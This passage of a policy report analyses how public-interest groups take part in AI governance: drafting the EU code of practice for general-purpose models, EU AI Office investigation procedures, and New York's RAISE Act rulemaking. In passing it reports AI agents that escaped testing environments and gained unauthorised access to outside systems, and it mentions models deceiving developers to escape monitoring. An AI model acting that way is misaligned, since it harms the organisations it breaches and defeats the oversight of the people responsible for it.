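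A conflict of this kind matters for compensation because the contractors reportedly reviewed or summarised written comments before they were used in drafting, and a scheme that paid participants according to their contribution would have relied on those summaries. However, nobody has shown that the contractors distorted any of them. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought these ties could be politically problematic.

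The complaint seems to have no published outcome. The complainants said in Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) that the Commission had not answered them. In 2026 the Ombudsman listed three open inquiries on AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concern how AI standards are made, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the code. None is about the contractors.

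### Following fundamental-rights risks through the drafts

The fiercest argument over the safety chapter was about which risks developers must look for. A developer that has to treat discrimination as a systemic risk must test its models for discrimination and reduce it, but if the risk is optional, the developer can decide that it does not apply.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft required companies to assess systemic risks, which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Companies could choose whether to assess a list of additional risks, which covered other threats to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged on the optional list.

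Under the third draft, companies now had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission, alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

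The final text took a middle position on discrimination. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but signatories must also follow a set process for identifying other systemic risks, which includes considering risks to fundamental rights. A company can no longer ignore the subject, though it still makes the first judgement about whether a risk is systemic.

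If Article 19 had claimed compensation for this last change, it would first have had to show what it had asked for. This is easy if a group keeps or publishes its submissions. For example, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis published its response to the 2024 consultation as *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). Article 19 could then have shown how the final text differed from the third draft.

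Article 19's claim would fail at the next step, connecting its comments to the changes in the code. The members of parliament and the other signatories of the open letter had asked for much the same thing, and some member states may have too. In the introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs told participants that their feedback had led to "substantial changes", which confirms that comments mattered but doesn't help any one group prove that its own did. California's rules would let Article 19 share the credit with others who made the same argument, but it would still need some evidence that its own work had assisted the chairs.

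The security company HackerOne stated in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflected many of its recommendations, including red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. HackerOne may have influenced the text, but its claim is weak evidence of that. The AI Act already required providers to carry out adversarial testing, which is much the same thing, so the chairs would have had to include it anyway. HackerOne also sells red teaming services and would not count as a public-interest participant.

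The request that most closely matches a change in the drafts came from Google and Microsoft, and outsiders know of it only because someone leaked the papers. The match doesn't prove that the papers caused the change. The chairs may have thought a short list of severe risks was more workable, feared that companies would not sign, or heard the same argument from governments.

The Commission holds better evidence: roughly 350 feedback forms on the first draft, about 150 on the second draft from the working group on risk assessment alone, and minutes of several workshops. People can request these under the EU's access-to-documents law, but the answer may take months and the Commission may press them to narrow the request. The forms would also only show who asked for what. Supporting a compensation claim would also have required the chairs to publish a table with each draft, listing the main changes,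 the submissions that had raised each point, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. The contractors were already processing the comments and could have prepared a first version. This would still have added a lot of work to a nine-month schedule, and unpaid chairs could reasonably have refused.

### How the process answers the six questions

The drafting ended in two identifiable decisions. The chairs settled the text, and the Commission and the AI Board then judged it adequate. This split makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a particular clause. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a separate case about energy reporting, in which the Commission's position was that it assesses the code as a whole and doesn't amend it. A group that disliked one measure could therefore complain to the chairs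 before publication, but had nobody to ask for a correction afterwards.

Participants had less than party status. They were registered and could comment on every draft and speak in some meetings, which is more than the public can do in an ordinary consultation. But they had no right to see the providers' submissions or to know what providers told the chairs in the workshops, so they could not respond to either. A specialist paid by a consumer group, for example, would not have known if a company had told the chairs that a proposed test was too expensive or did not work. The process was also not designed to examine developers' unpublished test results, because its purpose was to write general measures, not to judge any particular model.

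The AI Act requires a published assessment of whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the assessment need not explain why the chairs preferred one submission to another. The AI Office's only commitment on that point was that the final code should reflect the different submissions "as far as possible". Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the Commission makes the assessment itself and must take the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion. This makes it clearer whom future participants can address, but it gives them no stronger right to an explanation.

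The drafting process is weakest on review, because Article 56 gives participants no appeal. They can complain to the Ombudsman about how the Commission ran the process, but the Ombudsman cannot rewrite the code or order anyone to reopen it.

It was also not obvious who would pay. The Commission could have used the EU budget, as it did for the contractors. Charging the companies would have been harder, because signatories can withdraw at any time and a fee for signing would give developers another reason to stay out. A levy would have to apply to all providers of systemic-risk models, whether or not they had signed, and that would require new legislation.

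### What payment could and could not have bought

Since meetings were online, travel would have cost little, and nearly all the money would have gone on people's time. A funder could have paid in advance for somebody to read each draft within days, a specialist to judge whether a proposed evaluation would detect the risk in question, and a coordinator to help small groups divide the work. For illustration, paying one full-time specialist in each of 20 groups €8,000 a month for nine months would cost €1.44 million.

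The funder could have started from the list of organisations that passed the AI Office's eligibility checks, but those checks would not have been enough to decide whom to fund. The list included rightsholders' associations, whose members have money at stake in the copyright chapter. The European Writers' Council had reasonable complaints about the process, and its members are far less powerful than Google. A rule against funding anyone with a commercial stake would still exclude it, unless the rule made an exception for groups of individuals with small interests, as California's hardship test does. The requirement to represent a wider group could also have excluded a small research organisation with technical skills that others lacked.

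Better-funded groups would probably have produced more detailed comments, which might have improved some of the technical measures. It is much less clear that money would have changed the decision on discrimination, because the groups had already objected, as had members of parliament, who needed no funding to do so. The groups lacked access to the workshops where companies explained what they would accept, and the chairs had no duty to answer objections they rejected. The AI Office could have addressed both problems at little cost by admitting a few public-interest observers, sending out the promised minutes and publishing short reasons with each draft.

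Payment also could not have given the groups the companies' power to refuse to sign the code, which was a veto of sorts. The groups had none of the enforcement powers that tripartism would give them and could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders did leave, but other groups stayed because they feared that the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence helped to legitimise it.

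### Revision in 2026 and the signatories' taskforce

No formal revision of the code appears to have begun by early December 2026. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It may also propose a "streamlined process" for updates. The European Commission has said it will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it. It has made no equivalent promise to the civil society groups and academics who took part in the first drafting, and Article 56 does not oblige it to invite them back.

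Meanwhile, the companies that signed the code have set up a standing body, the Signatory Taskforce, to discuss what the existing text means and help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined, and the taskforce first met at the end of January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reported that most signatories have become members. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

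Only actual or potential providers of general-purpose models can sign the code, so a public-interest group cannot join the taskforce of signatories, even with funding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and membership, whereas participants had less information about the provider workshops. The taskforce cannot amend the code on its own, but much of the code uses general terms such as "appropriate" resources, and how the AI Office and the companies agree to interpret those terms could matter as much as an amendment.

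Outside experts also influence that understanding. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of one commitment in the safety chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for companies. It would be straightforward to fund a public-interest group to write a similar study or criticise this one, because the work has a defined subject and a visible product. The group would still depend on the AI Office to read what it writes.

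Civil society is represented on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission and the AI Board general advice on the Act and first met in June 2026. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The AI Office has proposed to seek advice on AI companions and AI agents, but not on the revision of the code. The forum could be useful for raising concerns, but its members have no seat in the signatories' discussions.

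If the AI Office reopens the text, it will probably start from the method it used before. It did so for a later code on AI-generated content, for which the European Commission (2025) again called for volunteers, appointed chairs and planned about ten months of drafting. A funder would then have to select groups before the call came out, because a grant approved halfway through the first comment period would arrive too late. The AI Office also sets the terms of participation in the call, so groups that want access to provider workshops, minutes or written reasons would need to ask for them before it is published. The code may not last, because the Act lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on it only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

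## EU investigations of AI model providers

An EU investigation of an AI company is the closest thing to a contested case in current frontier AI law. It concerns one company's conduct, whereas the code of practice contains general measures. The European Commission collects evidence, sends the company its preliminary findings, reads the reply and can impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court. But only the company is a party, so a consumer group has no right to join the case, read the file or answer the company's defence. A compensation scheme would therefore have nobody to pay until the EU changed these rules.

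### The first inquiries

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, as *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported, and covered security, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

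The best-known inquiries concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

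The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal proceeding by 6 December 2026. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

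The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A public-interest group with a good lawyer could contribute to this argument without seeing any secret evidence. At present it can publish its analysis or send it to the AI Office, but nobody has to reply.

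### From opening to fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission may open a proceeding when it is considering a fine, but it can use its investigative powers before then. It can also order interim measures before opening a proceeding if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Much of the important work may therefore be over before there is a formal proceeding that anyone could ask to join.

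To test a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what access the provider must give and by when. The decision can cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation.

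The Commission can appoint independent experts to run these tests. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through public procurement or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation gives only the provider under evaluation the right to submit written concerns about an expert.

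Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so opposing experts do not question each other in front of a decision-maker.

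Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the whole file unredacted if the provider names them in advance and they accept the Commission's terms of disclosure. They may not pass the contents on to the provider. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and its internal documents and those of the scientific panel are not accessible.

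The confidentiality rules particularly disadvantage public-interest groups. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission a document for a proceeding agrees that the Commission may disclose it under these rules. So if a group submitted its own tests of a model, the provider's experts could study them and write a rebuttal, but the group would have no right to see the rebuttal or the provider's own test results.

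If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has five years after the infringement ends to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total plus any time the case spends in court.

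If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it issues a decision closing the proceeding. It can reopen the case if, for example, the provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation doesn't expressly require the Commission to publish either kind of decision, but it lets companies mark secrets in one, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish. A scheme that paid for substantial contributions would need at least a redacted version that gives reasons.

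### What industry asked for

The Commission consulted on a draft of these rules in the spring of 2026. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, set out its objections in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final text gives them at least 21 days. CCIA Europe also asked for exceptions to the 50-page limit, but the final text kept the limit unchanged.

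The final text moved closer to the industry's position on two other points. CCIA Europe complained that providers had no formal way to object to an expert, and the final text lets them submit observations. CCIA Europe also opposed the power to make providers disable their logs, which it said would conflict with their cybersecurity duties. The Commission kept the power but limited it to what the evaluation needs. As with the code of practice, this doesn't prove that the association's comments caused the changes.

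CCIA Europe's most serious objection was to interim measures. It argued that the AI Act allows them only against AI systems, not the underlying models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers the Act does not grant. It also pointed out that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before the Commission imposed such a measure. The final text kept the power and did not add that right. A mistaken order could disrupt every business that relies on the model, so even people who want strict enforcement have reason to take the objection seriously. An EU court may eventually have to decide whether the power is lawful.

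CCIA Europe also raised two weaker objections. It feared that a provider could use the file to obtain another company's source code, but under the final text only named outside advisers see unredacted documents. It also argued that scientific panel members should not serve as evaluators because the Act does not give the panel that task, but Article 92(2) expressly lets the Commission appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

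Under the draft, a company that had complained about a provider could comment before the Commission closed the resulting case. CCIA Europe asked that the Commission instead decide on the evidence it already had. The final text kept the complainant's right. It gives a right to comment to only two others, the provider under investigation and a person protecting their own secrets.

### Who else can take part

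Outsiders can enter an investigation in four ways:

| Way in | Who can use it | What it can start | What they can see | What they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model | An investigation, if the AI Office decides to act | Nothing from the file by right | A plan to close a proceeding that began with their complaint |
| Scientific panel alert | A majority of the panel's members | An AI Office decision on whether to use its powers | Documents from a provider, for up to three members working on a task, if the AI Office agrees | Advice to the Commission, if the AI Office acts |
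| Advisory forum | Appointed members from industry, civil society and academia | Nothing directly, since it only advises | General updates on enforcement | Nothing in an individual case |
| Work as an expert | People whom the Commission appoints | Nothing, since the Commission has already chosen to test the model | The access to the model that their task needs | The Commission's questions about the model |

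Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers the right to complain. For example, a software company could use it if it built a medical assistant on another company's model and never received the documentation it was due. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint. They get a reference number, confidential treatment and a notice if the complaint is ineligible, but the Commission does not promise a deadline or a reasoned answer on the merits.

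A consumer group might qualify to complain if it offered an advice chatbot built on the model. But it would then be complaining as one of the model provider's business customers, and most groups that want to contest a safety claim have no other reason to run a chatbot.

Any person or organisation can complain about an AI system through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. It does cover systems that a company builds on its own model, according to guidance from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A group could therefore complain that a company's chatbot breaks the Act's transparency rules, but not that the company failed to assess the systemic risks of the model behind it. People with a professional connection to a provider can also report violations anonymously through a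 whistleblower tool, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

The scientific panel has more influence. It consists of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that it first met in person on 23 November 2026. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", for example if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members to send an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, test the model or take other measures. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not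 require it to explain why.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider if a panel member is leading a task that needs them and a third of the panel agrees. If the AI Office refuses such a request, it must give the panel its reasons.

A public-interest group can't file an alert, but it might persuade the panel to do so. The panel can hold hearings with outsiders to gather evidence for its tasks and alerts. Three members must ask for a hearing before the chair can have the secretariat organise one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A funder could pay for a group's time to test a publicly available model and present the results at a hearing. However, the group would need an invitation and would still know nothing about the provider's confidential reply.

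The advisory forum has less of a role in individual cases. Its members can't open a case, and the procedure doesn't entitle them to read the file or comment on preliminary findings. According to Uuk, the AI Office reported on its enforcement activities at the forum's November 2026 meeting, and the leaders of the scientific panel and the AI Board discussed how the three bodies could work together.

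Groups that want to influence an investigation have therefore used ordinary lobbying. In an open letter in November, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, the AI safety organisation CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the EU relies too heavily on providers' own declarations and needs the capacity to check them. Intervenor compensation could pay groups to do this checking, if they had access to the evidence.

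### Paying an expert and paying an opponent

The EU already pays some outside experts who help oversee AI companies. Under Regulation 2025/454, members of the scientific panel are paid when the Commission appoints them to lead or contribute to a task requested by the AI Office. The Commission can also reimburse their travel, within its budget. A task normally has one leader, called a rapporteur, and two contributors, so most of the 60 members may be unpaid at any one time.

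Members can be paid only for work the AI Office requests. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for this, so an expert who suspects a danger that the AI Office has overlooked must investigate it for free and persuade a majority of colleagues. If the AI Office then acts on the alert, a rapporteur and two contributors advise it, and these members could be paid if the AI Office requests the work. Paying members to prepare well-supported alerts would be a small change and would need no new rights for outsiders.

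A paid expert has some advantages over a paid intervenor. The expert may examine a model's weights or internal systems, whereas Roycroft, the economist in the AT&T merger case, worked from documents. Experts must also be independent of AI providers, and those on the panel must publish declarations of their interests. An intervenor openly argues for one side and may leave out evidence that weakens its case.

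Experts serve the Commission, which decides what questions they answer, when their work ends and what to do with the results. Experts on the panel act in a personal capacity, so a consumer group's employee could sit on it but couldn't represent the group. Confidentiality rules prevent them from telling the public what they found in a company's documents. If the Commission closed a case despite an expert's warning, the role would give the expert no right to appeal.

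In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, these experts improve the regulator's information without adding a third player. A company that captured the AI Office would not also have to win over the experts, because the AI Office could stop asking them questions. The panel can send unpaid alerts without being asked, which is a partial safeguard, but the AI Office still decides what to do about them. Paid opponents would be most useful when the regulator is reluctant to act, and paid experts when it is willing but lacks skills.

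### What competition procedure would add

The Commission could let outsiders take part in investigations of AI model providers without making them full parties, as it does in competition cases. Under Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004, anyone with a legitimate interest can lodge a formal complaint about a cartel or an abuse of market power. If the Commission then sends the company its objections, the complainant gets a non-confidential copy and can comment in writing. The Commission may also let the complainant speak at the oral hearing. If it intends to reject the complaint, it must give its reasons and consider the complainant's reply. A complainant who persists is entitled to a formal decision and can challenge it in court.

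People who haven't complained can also be heard if they show a sufficient interest. The Commission tells them what the case is about and sets a deadline for their written comments. Under Regulation 773/2004, consumer associations should generally qualify when a case concerns products or services that consumers use. Neither complainants nor these third parties get the same access to the file as the accused company, so their rights are weaker than those of an intervenor in California.

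Competition law also lets outsiders comment on settlements. If a company offers commitments to end a case, the Commission must publish a summary and allow at least a month for responses before making the commitments binding. The AI Act allows binding commitments too, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that these closely resemble those in competition law. But Regulation 2026/1755 contains no such comment period, so a provider and the AI Office could agree on safety measures before any outside specialist could object that they would not work.

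The Commission uses more open procedures in other cases that involve AI. It has opened competition investigations into conduct by Meta and Google concerning AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*. It also opened proceedings on how Google should share Android features and search data with rivals, including AI services, and planned to publish its preliminary findings for comment, according to Digital Watch's *The EU Commission opens DMA proceedings on Google interoperability and search data*. These cases concern competition and access, so a group could not use them to argue that a model is unsafe.

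To carry these rights over to AI investigations, the EU would have to make several changes:

- Article 89(2) of the AI Act would let any person or organisation with a legitimate interest complain about a model provider, and would name public-interest groups as eligible.
- Complainants and others with a sufficient interest would receive a non-confidential version of the preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to comment, as the provider does.
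- The Commission would have to give reasons when it rejected a complaint, in a decision that the complainant could challenge in court.
- The Commission would publish proposed commitments for comment before making them binding.
- Independent experts working for an admitted group could see relevant confidential evidence under terms like those for the provider's outside advisers.

The last change would go further than competition law, but without it a group could rarely contest a provider's test results. Widening the right to complain would require Parliament and the member states to amend the AI Act. The Commission could perhaps make some of the other changes by amending Regulation 2026/1755, which it has already used to give downstream complainants a right to comment. But providers could object that the Commission was creating rights the Act does not contain, much as CCIA Europe argued about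 interim measures. Putting all five changes in the Act would take longer but would be less open to that objection.

Competition procedure does not reimburse complainants for their work, and none of these changes would do so, so an amendment would need a separate clause on compensation. The Commission's file would show what a group had submitted, and a reasoned decision would show whether the Commission had used it. The clause would also have to cover cases that end in commitments or closure. Otherwise, a group could fail to recover its costs, as TURN did when the merger collapsed.

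### The case for speed and secrecy

There are good reasons to keep investigations small. Every admitted group would add submissions for officials to read and redacted documents for them to prepare, which could delay findings. AI companies replace their models quickly, and a finding about a model nobody uses any more has limited value. If agents are already breaking into other organisations' systems, a delay of several months could also allow further harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in the EU already complain about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

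Secrecy protects security as well as commercial interests. A file on the Hugging Face breach might show how an agent escaped its test environment or describe weaknesses that companies have not yet fixed. A leak of model weights would be worse, because whoever obtained them could run the model without the provider's safeguards.

These arguments are strongest early in a case, when the AI Office is gathering evidence or considering interim measures. They are weaker once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It must then wait at least 21 days for the provider's reply, and outsiders could comment during the same period. It must also prepare redacted documents for the provider, though a version for outsiders would probably need heavier redaction. Limiting the number and length of submissions would contain the remaining burden, and groups with similar views could share an expert.

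The current rules let the provider's external lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, including secret evidence. A specialist working for a consumer group could accept the same confidentiality terms as one working for OpenAI. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, however, so the Commission would have reason to admit very few people and to withhold model weights and details of unpatched weaknesses from them.

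## Making rules under the New York, California and Illinois frontier AI laws

New York offers public-interest groups the most opportunity to participate of the three states with frontier AI laws. Its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules under the law, and state procedure requires the department to take comments and explain why it rejected any significant alternative. California's law doesn't give its agency a general power to make rules, and the Illinois law doesn't expressly grant one. But commenters in New York would not see the incident reports and risk summaries that companies send to the state. The department can charge large frontier developers for the cost of oversight, but it would probably need new legislation to spend that money on outside participants.

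### What the three laws leave to an agency

The three laws use the same template, according to the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also follow its framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

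Each company writes its own framework, and no agency has to approve it. Legislators also set the main thresholds. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated an amended version with lawmakers. She signed the amended version, which uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The agencies therefore have much less to decide than a utilities commission, which sets the price customers pay.

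| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Power to make rules | Whatever rules the law needs | No broad power | No express power |
| How the agency accepts a federal substitute | By regulation | By regulation | By a notice on its website |
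| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Charge on large frontier developers | A share of the agency's costs | None | A share of the agency's costs |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts New York's power with California's. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes, but the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. A group that wants stricter duties in California therefore has to lobby legislators.

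Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency sets the form of the statement that developers must file, creates a way to report incidents, estimates its costs and collects a fee to cover them. Its most important decision is which federal laws, regulations or guidance meet the Act's conditions, one of which is that the federal text requires substantially equivalent audits. After consulting the attorney general, the agency must designate any that qualify on its website. A developer that declares it will follow a designated text counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act as long as it follows that text. In New York, a federal substitute replaces only the duty to report incidents.

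People could reasonably disagree about whether a federal audit rule is equivalent, and a mistaken designation could release every developer from the Illinois requirements. The Act does not mention public comments on a designation. However, the agency may have rulemaking powers under other Illinois laws, and a designation may count as a rule under the state's general law on administrative procedure. A group could argue for a comment period on that basis. New York's office can designate a federal substitute only by regulation, so the public would normally get a chance to comment there.

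### New York's oversight office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be DIGIT's deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, to register.

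To register, a developer files a statement giving its business names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and renews it every two years or when the facts change. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The main difference from a licence is that registration involves no judgement about whether a model is safe.

If a developer fails to register or files false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. This is the only hearing the Act mentions, and it would be about whether the developer had met these filing requirements. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

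Larger penalties require a lawsuit. If a company breaks its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Private groups cannot sue under the Act, so a public-interest group cannot act as the additional enforcer that tripartism calls for. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

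Rulemaking is therefore the main way for an outside group to influence how the Act works. Section 1429, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), authorises the office to adopt rules "as needed". It also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after a critical safety incident.

The definition of a critical safety incident would be an obvious subject for a rule. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 might not have met this definition even if the Act had been in force. A rule could require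 developers to report such near misses too. Developers might answer that section 1429 allows a rule to require more information about serious incidents but not to add a new category of incident, and a court could agree.

The office could also specify how much detail a framework needs. New York's Act requires each developer to describe "in detail" how it handles ten subjects, such as its use of outside evaluators, while the Illinois Act requires only a description of its approach.

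The office is less likely to have the power to require particular safeguards. Hochul has said that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler, but the Act mostly requires companies to disclose their practices and follow them. If a rule prescribed a new technical safeguard, opponents could object that the Legislature had not authorised it.

### A New York rulemaking step by step

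The State Administrative Procedure Act governs how New York agencies make rules. If DIGIT wanted to require reports of near misses, a paid participant could do useful work at almost every stage:

1. **Preparation.** The department drafts the rule and may consult people informally. A group could propose wording at this stage, but it has no right to see the draft or attend the department's meetings with developers.
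2. **Proposal.** The department publishes a notice in the State Register, the official weekly journal of rulemaking. The notice comes with a statement of the rule's purpose, its expected costs, the alternatives the department considered and any studies it relied on. A specialist could check those studies and cost estimates.
3. **Comments.** The public has at least 60 days to comment. The department doesn't have to hold a hearing unless a statute requires one, and section 1429 does not. A group could explain which near misses give the best warning of a catastrophe and offer alternative wording.
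4. **Revision.** If the department changes the proposal substantially, it publishes the revised text and takes comments for another 45 days. A group would need money left at this point, because the revision may respond to objections from developers that nobody has answered yet.
5. **Adoption.** The department publishes the final rule with an assessment of the comments. The assessment must summarise and analyse the issues people raised, give reasons for rejecting significant alternatives and describe any changes the department made because of comments.
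6. **Court review.** Opponents have four months to challenge the rule in a state court, which can annul it if it is arbitrary or if the department skipped a required step. A group could defend the rule or, if it has standing, attack it.

This procedure differs from the drafting of the EU code of practice mainly in how comments are assessed. Article 19 would have struggled to show that its comments had changed the text of the EU code. In New York, the department must describe the changes that resulted from comments, so a group claiming payment could point to a passage in an official document. That passage might not identify the group's own comment, because the department can combine comments by issue and need not name the people who made them. A compensation scheme could fix this with little extra work by requiring the department to number the comments and cite the numbers.

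The duty to give reasons requires the department to explain why it rejected a significant alternative, but lets it deal with a general complaint in a sentence. A group should therefore spend its money on drafting precise wording and estimating what it would cost developers. Such a submission is harder to dismiss. It also gives the group a clearer record to support a later claim for payment, whether the scheme pays for adopted proposals or for useful information.

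Of the six questions for judging a forum, court review is probably the one on which New York does worse in practice than on paper. New York courts generally require an organisation that challenges a government decision to show that at least one member would suffer a harm different from the public's. A developer that has to file more reports can show this easily. A group worried about a catastrophe faces a risk that everyone shares, so a court might refuse to hear its challenge. Legislators could solve this problem by giving registered participants an express right to seek court review.

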